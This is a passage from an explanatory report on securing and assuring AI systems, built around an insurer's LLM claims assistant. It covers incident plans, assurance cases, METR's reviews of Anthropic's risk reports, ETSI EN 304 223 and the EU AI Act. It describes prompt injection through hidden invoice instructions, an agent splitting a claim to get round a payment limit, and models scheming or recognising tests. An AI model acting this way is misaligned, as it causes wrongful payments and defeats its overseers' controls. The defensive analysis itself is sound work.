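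Outsiders will find some weaknesses before the insurer does. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up a channel for reporting them. The insurer could publish an address, say what researchers may test, and promise a reply within a few days. The person who receives a report needs the authority to stop automatic payments, or a fraudster may use the weakness while the report waits in a queue. The insurer should also pass the report to its model supplier because, as Vassilev points out, attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually exploit it in others soon afterwards.

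The three agencies also want organisations to record near-misses. For example, if a hidden instruction makes the assistant request a payment and the payment program rejects the request, the insurer loses no money and learns what to test next.

### Repairing, re-testing and going back

Blocking the exact wording of a successful attack is the quickest repair but the least useful, because the fraudster can reword it. The insurer should first check whether a rule in the payment program would have prevented the loss. If so, adding that rule will also stop new attacks. Otherwise, the insurer may need to change the system prompt, remove one of the assistant's tools or ask the supplier for a better model.

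After any change to the model, prompt, tools or filters, the insurer should repeat its tests with old attacks and ordinary messages. Suppose 1% of the attacks used to succeed and an update raises this to 3%. In 300 attempts, the average number of successes rises from three to nine. If the insurer treats seven or more successes as a warning, it will detect the change about 79% of the time and raise a false alarm after about 3% of harmless updates.

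An attack developed against one model often fails against its successor, which the insurer could mistake for better security. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so others can't run them against each new model. The insurer therefore needs its own testers, human or automated, to develop new attacks on each important update.

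If an update goes wrong, the insurer needs to restore a version that worked. To do this, it needs to keep the old prompt, tool settings, filters, payment rules and classifier together, since an old prompt may behave differently with a new tool. A rented model is harder to restore because the supplier may have withdrawn it, so the contract should guarantee that the previous version stays available for some months. Restoring a version also restores its weaknesses, so any attack the update was meant to stop will work again.

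In the meantime, the insurer can more safely send every payment to staff by using one switch in the payment program. At 40 payments a day and three minutes each, this takes two hours of work a day, so managers shouldn't hesitate to use the switch, even on weak evidence.

### Planning for an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA divide their advice into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that use them. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without anyone instructing it to. This would include the assistant splitting a claim in two, unprompted, to get round the payment limit. It excludes a payment caused by an attacker's hidden instruction, because the agent was instructed to make it.

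The insurer won't know at first which of these has happened, so its plan should begin in the same way for both. For a suspicious payment of 4,800 euros, the plan might be:

1. The member of staff who notices it turns off automatic payments, without needing a manager's approval.
2. The security team copies the logs and the current settings before anyone changes them, because a repair could destroy the evidence.
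3. It cancels any passwords or access keys that the assistant could have exposed, and the finance team asks the bank to recall the payment.
4. Investigators search the logs for similar messages, accounts and garages.
5. The insurer tells the people affected and the supplier, and repairs the fault.
6. Testers repeat the original attack and new versions of it. A named manager then decides whether automatic payments can resume.

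A rehearsal will show whether this works. Staff may discover that the only person who knows how to turn off the payments is on holiday, or that restoring the old version takes two days.

The official guidance still has gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a November report on a meeting held in May with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. ("SI" is the term that US agencies now use for AI.) It lists areas for further work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility among the companies that develop models, those that deploy them, and users. NIST also plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, although it revised that guide as recently as April 2025 (NIST, 2025).

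The division of responsibility is a practical problem for the insurer because neither it nor the supplier can explain the bad payment alone. The insurer has the claimant's messages and the payment records, while the supplier knows whether the model changed that week and whether other customers have reported the same attack. Until there is a common rule, the insurer should specify in its contract what the supplier must hand over and how quickly.

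NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the May meeting, separates attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunction, and outlines plans for different guidance on each. This makes sense for specialists, but a small insurer will probably have the same four or five people dealing with both. One plan with separate instructions for the later steps would serve it better.

### Retiring the system

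When the insurer replaces its fraud classifier, it should keep the old version until the new one has proved reliable, in case it needs to switch back. After that, the old version is only a risk, and the insurer should delete it securely, in line with ETSI's standard. The insurer's list of components should show where the copies are, including those in backups, on test machines and in any files a contractor holds.

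The insurer has to keep some records, because a claimant may dispute a decision years later and the insurer will need to show which version of the model made it and on what information. It can keep those records without keeping a working model.

When the insurer stops using the assistant, it can easily forget to close the assistant's account. If the account stays active, anyone who obtains the password can still read claims or request payments. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October got in with a key that nobody had cancelled. The insurer should cancel the retired assistant's passwords and keys first, then try each one to confirm that it no longer works.

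## Arguing that a system is trustworthy and having outsiders check the argument

Before the assistant starts paying claims, a named manager has to accept the remaining risk. By then the insurer has a threat model, payment rules, test results and an incident plan, but the manager still needs to know whether these justify going ahead. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out the reasoning for such a decision in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. They call it a safety case when the concern is harm to people.

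The argument starts with a claim that specifies a use, a setting and a limit, because a claim like "the assistant is secure" is too vague to support or refute. The author divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. The author also lists the assumptions that the argument relies on but doesn't prove, and the known counter-arguments, each with a reply or an admission that there isn't one.

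### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method shows how to build a safety case for a machine learning component while developing it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, concentrate on models trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, so the method suits the insurer's fraud classifier better than its assistant. They had cars and medical devices in mind, but the insurer could treat a wrong payment as the harm. The stages are:

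1. Scoping. The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the model has to meet. If ordinary software or a person also guards against a failure, the model may have less to prove. The team has to allow for people's tendency to trust a model too much.
2. Requirements. The team turns these into something it can measure. For example, a car may have to locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Requirements also have to reflect how harmful each error is, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.
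3. Data. The team specifies what the data must cover, how accurate the labels must be and how balanced the examples must be. It then collects separate datasets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. Complete coverage is rarely possible. With 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.
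4. Learning. The developers train several candidate models, test them and choose one. They keep a log of their decisions and the reasons for them.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, and try to find realistic conditions in which it fails. Every requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof. A proof that tiny changes to pixels can't alter an answer says little about how the model copes with rain.
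6. Deployment. The team tests the model inside the complete system, and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. If a car's model works only in daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets dark.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and the parts together form the safety case. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence. A small insurer might reasonably keep the six stages but write much shorter documents.

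AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct, including how much risk is acceptable, and records that assumption. If the insurer has set the wrong objective, its classifier could pass all six stages and still do the wrong thing. A separate York method called SACE, which the Lloyd's Register Foundation describes as sitting above AMLAS, covers the whole system and its environment in eight stages.

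The insurer can't carry out the data and learning stages for its assistant, because another company trained the language model. Its argument that the assistant is trustworthy therefore has to rely heavily on the payment program and on what happens when the assistant is in use.

### A small case for the insurer's assistant

The insurer might claim that wrong payments will cost no more than 60,000 euros in any 90-day period if the assistant automatically pays motor claims below 5,000 euros for the next six months. It could support this with four sub-claims.

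| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment program rejects every request that breaks its rules | Tests with forbidden requests, and the results of red-teaming | The assistant has no other way to move money | A fraudster could trick staff into changing an account number |
| False claims that satisfy the rules cost at most 50,000 euros in 90 days | Investigation of 200 automatic payments a month, chosen at random | The payment log is complete | Some false claims fool investigators too |
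| Wrong sums on honest claims cost at most 10,000 euros in 90 days | Staff recalculate a random sample of payments | The payment log is complete | A wrong repair estimate would mislead both the assistant and the staff |
| If conditions change, staff stop automatic payments before losses reach the limit | Drift alarms, and rehearsals of switching the payments off | The payment log is complete | A new kind of fraud that looks like honest claims sets off no alarm |

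The evidence has to be strong enough to support the number in the sub-claim. At 40 automatic payments a day, the insurer makes 3,600 in 90 days, and investigators check 600 of them. Suppose they find three false claims, and the average payment is 1,000 euros. They can be 95% confident that the rate of false claims is below about 1.3%, which corresponds to 47 payments, or 47,000 euros. This supports the sub-claim, but a fourth false claim would raise the upper limit to about 55,000 euros, which is too high to support it.

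This calculation also assumes that false claims are no larger than average. If fraudsters typically ask for 2,000 euros, three false claims in the sample would be consistent with losses of about 93,000 euros. The insurer should add this counter-argument to the table, and could respond by lowering the limit for automatic payments.

### How doubts combine

Suppose the manager is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims, and the doubts are independent. The main claim needs all four to be true, so the manager can be only 0.95⁴, or 81%, confident in the whole argument. With ten sub-claims, that confidence would fall to 60%. To be 95% confident in an argument with four sub-claims, the manager would need to be about 98.7% confident in each.

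If the doubts are not independent, confidence in the whole could be anywhere from 80%, if no two sub-claims could be false together, to 95%, if all four were always true or false together. Shared doubts therefore help only if the manager counted them when arriving at 95% for each sub-claim, and people who judge sub-claims one at a time can easily take a shared assumption for granted.

In the insurer's case, three of the sub-claims depend on a complete payment log. Suppose a software fault leaves out every payment made after a time-out. Investigators would not pick these payments for their random sample, staff would not recalculate them, and the alarms would not count them, so all three sub-claims would lose their support. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault, and the manager's 95% figures assumed the log was complete, confidence in the main claim falls to 0.9 × 0.81, or 73%. Comparing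 the log with the bank's statements every month would remove most of this doubt, and is probably the most valuable check the insurer could add because it strengthens three sub-claims.

The arithmetic is more favourable when several pieces of evidence support the same sub-claim. If two independent checks each miss a problem 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time. The benefit disappears if both checks rely on the same faulty log.

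These percentages are mostly opinions, and no test could confirm that a manager should be 95% confident rather than 90%. The calculation is still useful because it shows that an argument can be much weaker than any of its parts.

### The Nimrod inquiry and the search for support

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA with colleagues, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and stop after finding enough.

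The standard example of a poor safety case is the one BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft it manufactured. In September 2006, not long after that work, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over the work. Writing on safety cases for advanced AI, such as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), still refers to the inquiry.

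An insurer whose assistant has made no known bad payments for a year could easily make the same mistake. Defenders of assurance cases reply that independent reviewers can correct for the author's bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives this some support. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means deceiving its overseers in pursuit of hidden aims. They found gaps that were important given how much depended on the decision to release the model, but attributed them to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. They also worried that published criticism might discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

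But independence doesn't guarantee a careful review. The defence company QinetiQ was an independent adviser to the Nimrod project, and Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work when it should not have.

Another reply is that authors should record counter-arguments and decide in advance what would change their minds. The insurer could write into its case that automatic payments will stop if investigators find four false claims among the 600. If it chose the number after seeing the results, it would be tempted to explain the fourth one away. The insurer could also give two fraud investigators a week to try to refute each sub-claim, and judge their work by the problems they find. Using investigators this way seems the better remedy for bias because it gives someone a reason to look for flaws, but it still depends on managers being willing to act on bad news.

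### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this kind about much larger dangers. One chapter considers whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims their developer did not intend. Its eight main claims fall roughly into four groups:

- The models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly.
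- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely if it would affect a model's behaviour generally, and the expected harm is low if it appears only in certain situations. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, or that someone engineered deliberately, is also low.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned, though Anthropic is less sure of this for general misalignment that it has not noticed.
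- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

The claim about general, unnoticed misalignment rests on four pieces of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training that Anthropic designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic thinks the four together support a stronger conclusion than any one does alone, which is reasonable if they can fail independently. However, one limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the tests of the current models and probably the reassuring experience with earlier ones too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic's overall rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

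METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

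Anyone who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic will miss most of this. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, whereas one that depends on good safeguards might hold for longer. Similarly, if the insurer has lost no money because few fraudsters have tried to deceive its assistant, last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's.

METR had previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the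 conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown that the model could not automate research and development.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

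### Assessors inside the companies

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could examine its reasoning but not check it against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

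Newer arrangements give outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

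Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models. The outside teams use their own methods to assess particular capabilities, which for GPT-5 included working alone on long tasks, deceiving overseers and carrying out cyberattacks. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the company's internal records support its safety claims.

At Anthropic, access and publication rights depend on the arrangement:

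| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | More limited rights than METR's |

Even without a veto, a developer can limit what outsiders can check by redacting an assessment. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders therefore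 know how much of the argument they can't check, but they have to trust METR's judgement about it.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

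METR has published unfavourable judgements of Anthropic's arguments and disclosed the redactions, which partly eases the worry about social ties. It has not yet had to publish a finding that a model is too dangerous to use, which would be a harder test of its independence. OpenAI has also used METR's tests, so if METR's methods miss something, the assessments of both companies may miss it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An assessor who reads every internal document can discover that a company left out a bad result, but still has no reliable way to measure the risk.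 Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can dispute it and standards can develop.

### Choosing a reviewer for the insurer

The insurer's claims are much easier to check because they concern euros, accounts and dates. The insurer still has to choose a reviewer who can answer the question it cares about.

A consultant who reads the assurance case for two days might notice that three of the sub-claims depend on the same log, but could not tell whether the log is complete or whether the staff reported their test results honestly. An outside testing company could attack a copy of the system and find a hidden instruction that works, but if it found nothing, the insurer would learn only that those testers had failed in the time they had.

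To check the log, someone has to compare it with the bank's records. A reviewer with this access could also look for tests that the staff ran but did not mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of leading AI companies read the raw test results as well as the safety case, and consider whether staff actively look for hidden weaknesses. The insurer would have to let the reviewer see some claimants' medical details or remove those details first.

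Published reviews of the model's developer are a poor substitute for any of this. METR's judgement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe has almost no bearing on whether an assistant built on one of them will pay for an undamaged car. A certificate for the supplier's management procedures would not settle that question either.

The insurer should also decide how unfavorable findings will be handled before the review starts. If the reviewer reports only to the manager who wants automatic payments, that manager can ask for a milder draft or let the contract lapse. The contract could instead require the reviewer to send the full report to the board and the manager at the same time, and require a written reply to each finding before the payments begin.

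## Standards, certification and legal requirements

When the insurer asks its language-model supplier for evidence of security, the supplier may send a certificate. A certificate usually means that someone has done a conformity assessment, a check that a product or organisation meets a standard or law. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people among the things an assessor might examine, so the insurer first has to find out which of these the certificate covers.

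A management certificate covers how an organisation works, such as whether it assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own decisions. A product certificate covers the features of a particular system, such as its access controls and logs. A behaviour certificate covers test results, such as how often one version of a model gave wrong answers. A supplier could follow an excellent risk procedure and still release a model that obeys 4% of hidden instructions. A behaviour certificate would include that figure, but it would be out of date once the supplier changed the model.

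One certifier may offer several kinds of certification. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that the British standards body BSI introduced separate schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management. A buyer who noticed only BSI's name on a certificate could easily mistake one scheme for another.

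### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
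- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These can conflict, as when differentially private training made VaultGemma less accurate, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to balance them. The framework sets no pass mark, so it works best as a list of questions. For instance, checking the insurer's threat model against the framework shows that it covers security and privacy in detail, but not how staff would explain a high fraud score to an honest claimant.

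ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, as Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* explains. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against the standard. At the insurer, the auditor would check that someone has assessed the risk of automatic payments and that managers review the assessment. The standard doesn't specify how large an automatic payment may be, so the insurer could be certified with a limit of either 5,000 or 50,000 euros.

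### The 13 principles of ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's European standard, EN 304 223, deals with the security of AI models and systems. It builds on the joint guidelines of 2023 and a British code of practice. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It doesn't apply to systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles follow the life of a system:

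| Phase | Principles | One requirement, applied to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Teach staff about threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Before deciding to build the assistant, document the problem it should solve and its security risks |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test | Rerun evaluations on the supplier's model before using it |
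| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell claimants how the insurer uses and stores their data, including for retraining |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and fixes; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the assistant and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Securely delete the old classifier's data and settings |

Under the design requirements, developers have to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need. If the assistant reads only text, for example, the insurer should ask whether it can disable the model's ability to process sound. During development, developers must keep non-public training data within the training and development environments. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with users.

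ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. The insurer has to log what its assistant does, but analysing the logs is only a recommendation, so it could conform to the standard without anyone reading them. Using independent security testers and treating a major update as a new version are also only recommendations.

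The standard also assigns each principle to particular roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put it to use, and data custodians control the data. The insurer has all three roles for its fraud classifier. For the assistant, the AI company is the model's developer and the insurer is the operator. The insurer is arguably a developer too, since it wrote the system prompt and connected the payment tool. If so, it must also document the design and keep an audit trail.

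If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the end-users. This duty is awkward for the insurer because its assistant's end-users are claimants, and it would have to tell possible fraudsters that hidden instructions sometimes work. A detailed description of the risk is only recommended, so a general warning would probably be enough.

### What an assessor still has to decide

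ETSI intends a companion specification, TS 104 216, to explain how to evaluate a system against the standard's provisions, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to the public-sector news site Wired-Gov. Assessors hardly need it for the simplest provisions. For example, anyone can check in a few minutes whether the insurer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

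Other provisions leave much more to the assessor. Principle 2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Suppose the insurer's testers make 300 attempts with hidden instructions, the assistant requests a payment in 12 of them, and the payment program blocks 11. An assessor judging the model would find a failure rate of 4%, while one judging the whole system would find a single loss, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6% if the attempts were independent. The standard doesn't specify whether either figure is acceptable or how capable the attacker should be, although attacker capability greatly affected the results in the tests of Gemini 4 Argon.

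Principle 2 also limits permissions to those "required for functionality" and requires an assessment of their risks. If the insurer defines the assistant's function as paying small motor claims, the assistant needs permission to pay, but if its function is to help claimants settle their claims, staff could approve every payment instead. Even under the first definition, an assessor might ask why the limit is 5,000 euros when most claims are below 2,000. The answer depends on how much the insurer values speed, which is a business decision.

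TS 104 216 could reduce these disagreements by setting a minimum number of attempts and stating what the attackers must know, as long as it doesn't prescribe a fixed list of attacks.

The system may also change after the assessment. ETSI (2026) considers traditional audits, which examine a system at one point in time, insufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 instead describes automated, continuous assessment. This works well for measures a program can check every day, such as whether the payment rules still reject forbidden requests, but much less well for judging whether the assistant needs its permissions.

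### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

ETSI's standard is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for certain sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, CV sorting and emotion recognition as examples. The Act's own list also covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not motor claims, so the insurer's two models are probably not high-risk. They would be if the insurer added a tool that judged nervousness from claimants' voices.

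Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. These terms cover different problems:

- Accuracy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to declare its accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use.
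- Robustness. The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its contact with people and other systems. Backup plans can help. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider has to reduce feedback loops like the one between the fraud classifier and its investigators.
- Cybersecurity. The system has to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider has to deal with data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

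The article therefore covers both attacks and accidents, but it gives no figures. It leaves measurement partly to benchmarks that the Commission must encourage others to develop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. It is also unclear how the article applies when a system's users are dishonest. The cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", but a policyholder who hides an instruction in an invoice is an authorised user of the assistant. A court might well decide that nobody had authorised the hidden instruction.

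### How standards give a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

1. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. The Commission checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
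3. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then a harmonised standard with legal effect.
4. Authorities presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the law, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* reproduces this rule.

A provider may demonstrate compliance without following the standard, perhaps with an assurance case. This takes more work, and an authority may not accept the result.

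*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) shows that for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including education, employment and law enforcement, providers assess their own systems before sale, with no outside check. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission, and otherwise need an outside body. AI in products such as machinery and toys goes through the existing procedures for those products.

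Jacobs and colleagues argue that this last arrangement can miss AI-specific risks. AI in such a product counts as high-risk only if the older product law already requires an outside assessment, and the people who wrote that law may not have had AI in mind. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises outside assessors, so they may favour outside assessment. However, the gap they describe follows from the text of the law.

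### The position in late 2026

Most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first, EN 18286, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

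EN 18286 is a management standard, so a provider that follows it is not presumed to meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Following ETSI EN 304 223 doesn't create that presumption either, because in October EN 18286 was the only standard that gave any presumption of conformity. A provider could therefore follow every published standard and still have to justify its own claim that its model resists data poisoning.

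The EU has postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. Parliament approved an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline for the listed uses.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
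| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the one behind the insurer's assistant, have had separate duties since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for those duties. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

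Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards are developed. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's office announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more here than for an ordinary technical standard, because the details will largely determine what "appropriate" robustness means in practice.

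### Whether certification improves outcomes

It is too early to know whether these rules reduce harm. ETSI's standard is a year old, the first harmonised standard appeared in October, and the high-risk duties have not started. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed since 2023, but simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate and might have fewer incidents even if certification had no effect.

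Some of the most useful evidence on third-party auditing comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

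This suggests that audits can improve behaviour, but that the result depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act on this point, because the private bodies that assess high-risk systems have contracts with the providers. The comparison is imperfect, because a second inspector can check a smoke reading at the same chimney, while two competent testers may get very different results from the same model. The market for outside checks is also immature. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, the British government was still exploring how to support high-quality assurance services.

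### Baseline rules and their critics

Baseline rules most help organisations that would otherwise do very little, like those in the World Economic Forum's survey that had no process for assessing their AI tools. Many of ETSI's requirements, including the inventory of components, would help them and require no advanced research. A shared standard also gives a small buyer something specific to demand from a large supplier.

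Critics worry that companies will produce documents instead of improving their systems, and some compliance guidance could allow this. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS converts Article 15 into actions that include yes-or-no checks. One check in its guidance, *Article 15*, is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider whose system failed every test could truthfully answer yes. Asking for the results and test conditions would fix this, but reviewing them takes an assessor longer and requires more skill.

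Exaggerated claims make the problem worse. In the announcement of EN 304 223, the chair of the responsible committee promised organisations "full confidence" in secure AI systems (ETSI, 2026). According to the standard itself, however, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A manager who read only the announcement might remove the limits in the payment program.

Workload is a more serious objection for small companies. If an insurer had to document all 49 provisions that contain a requirement, and each took two working days, the work would take one person nearly half a working year. A large insurer could manage this, but one with a security team of four or five people might have to take the time from testing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the changes in the amending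 law are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave the EU more time.

Postponing the duties was reasonable, because companies would have struggled to meet them in August 2026 without the standards that explain them. But people whose credit or job applications go through these systems will wait another 16 months for protection, and companies still have to plan without knowing what most of the standards will require. The technology is also moving faster than the standards bodies. When the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, few companies had language-model agents that could spend money.

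An insurer can use parts of ETSI's standard now by writing them into its supplier contracts. The contracts could require suppliers to share security test findings, give early access to new versions and disclose threats they can't resolve. ETSI only recommends the first two, but a contract can make all three binding.
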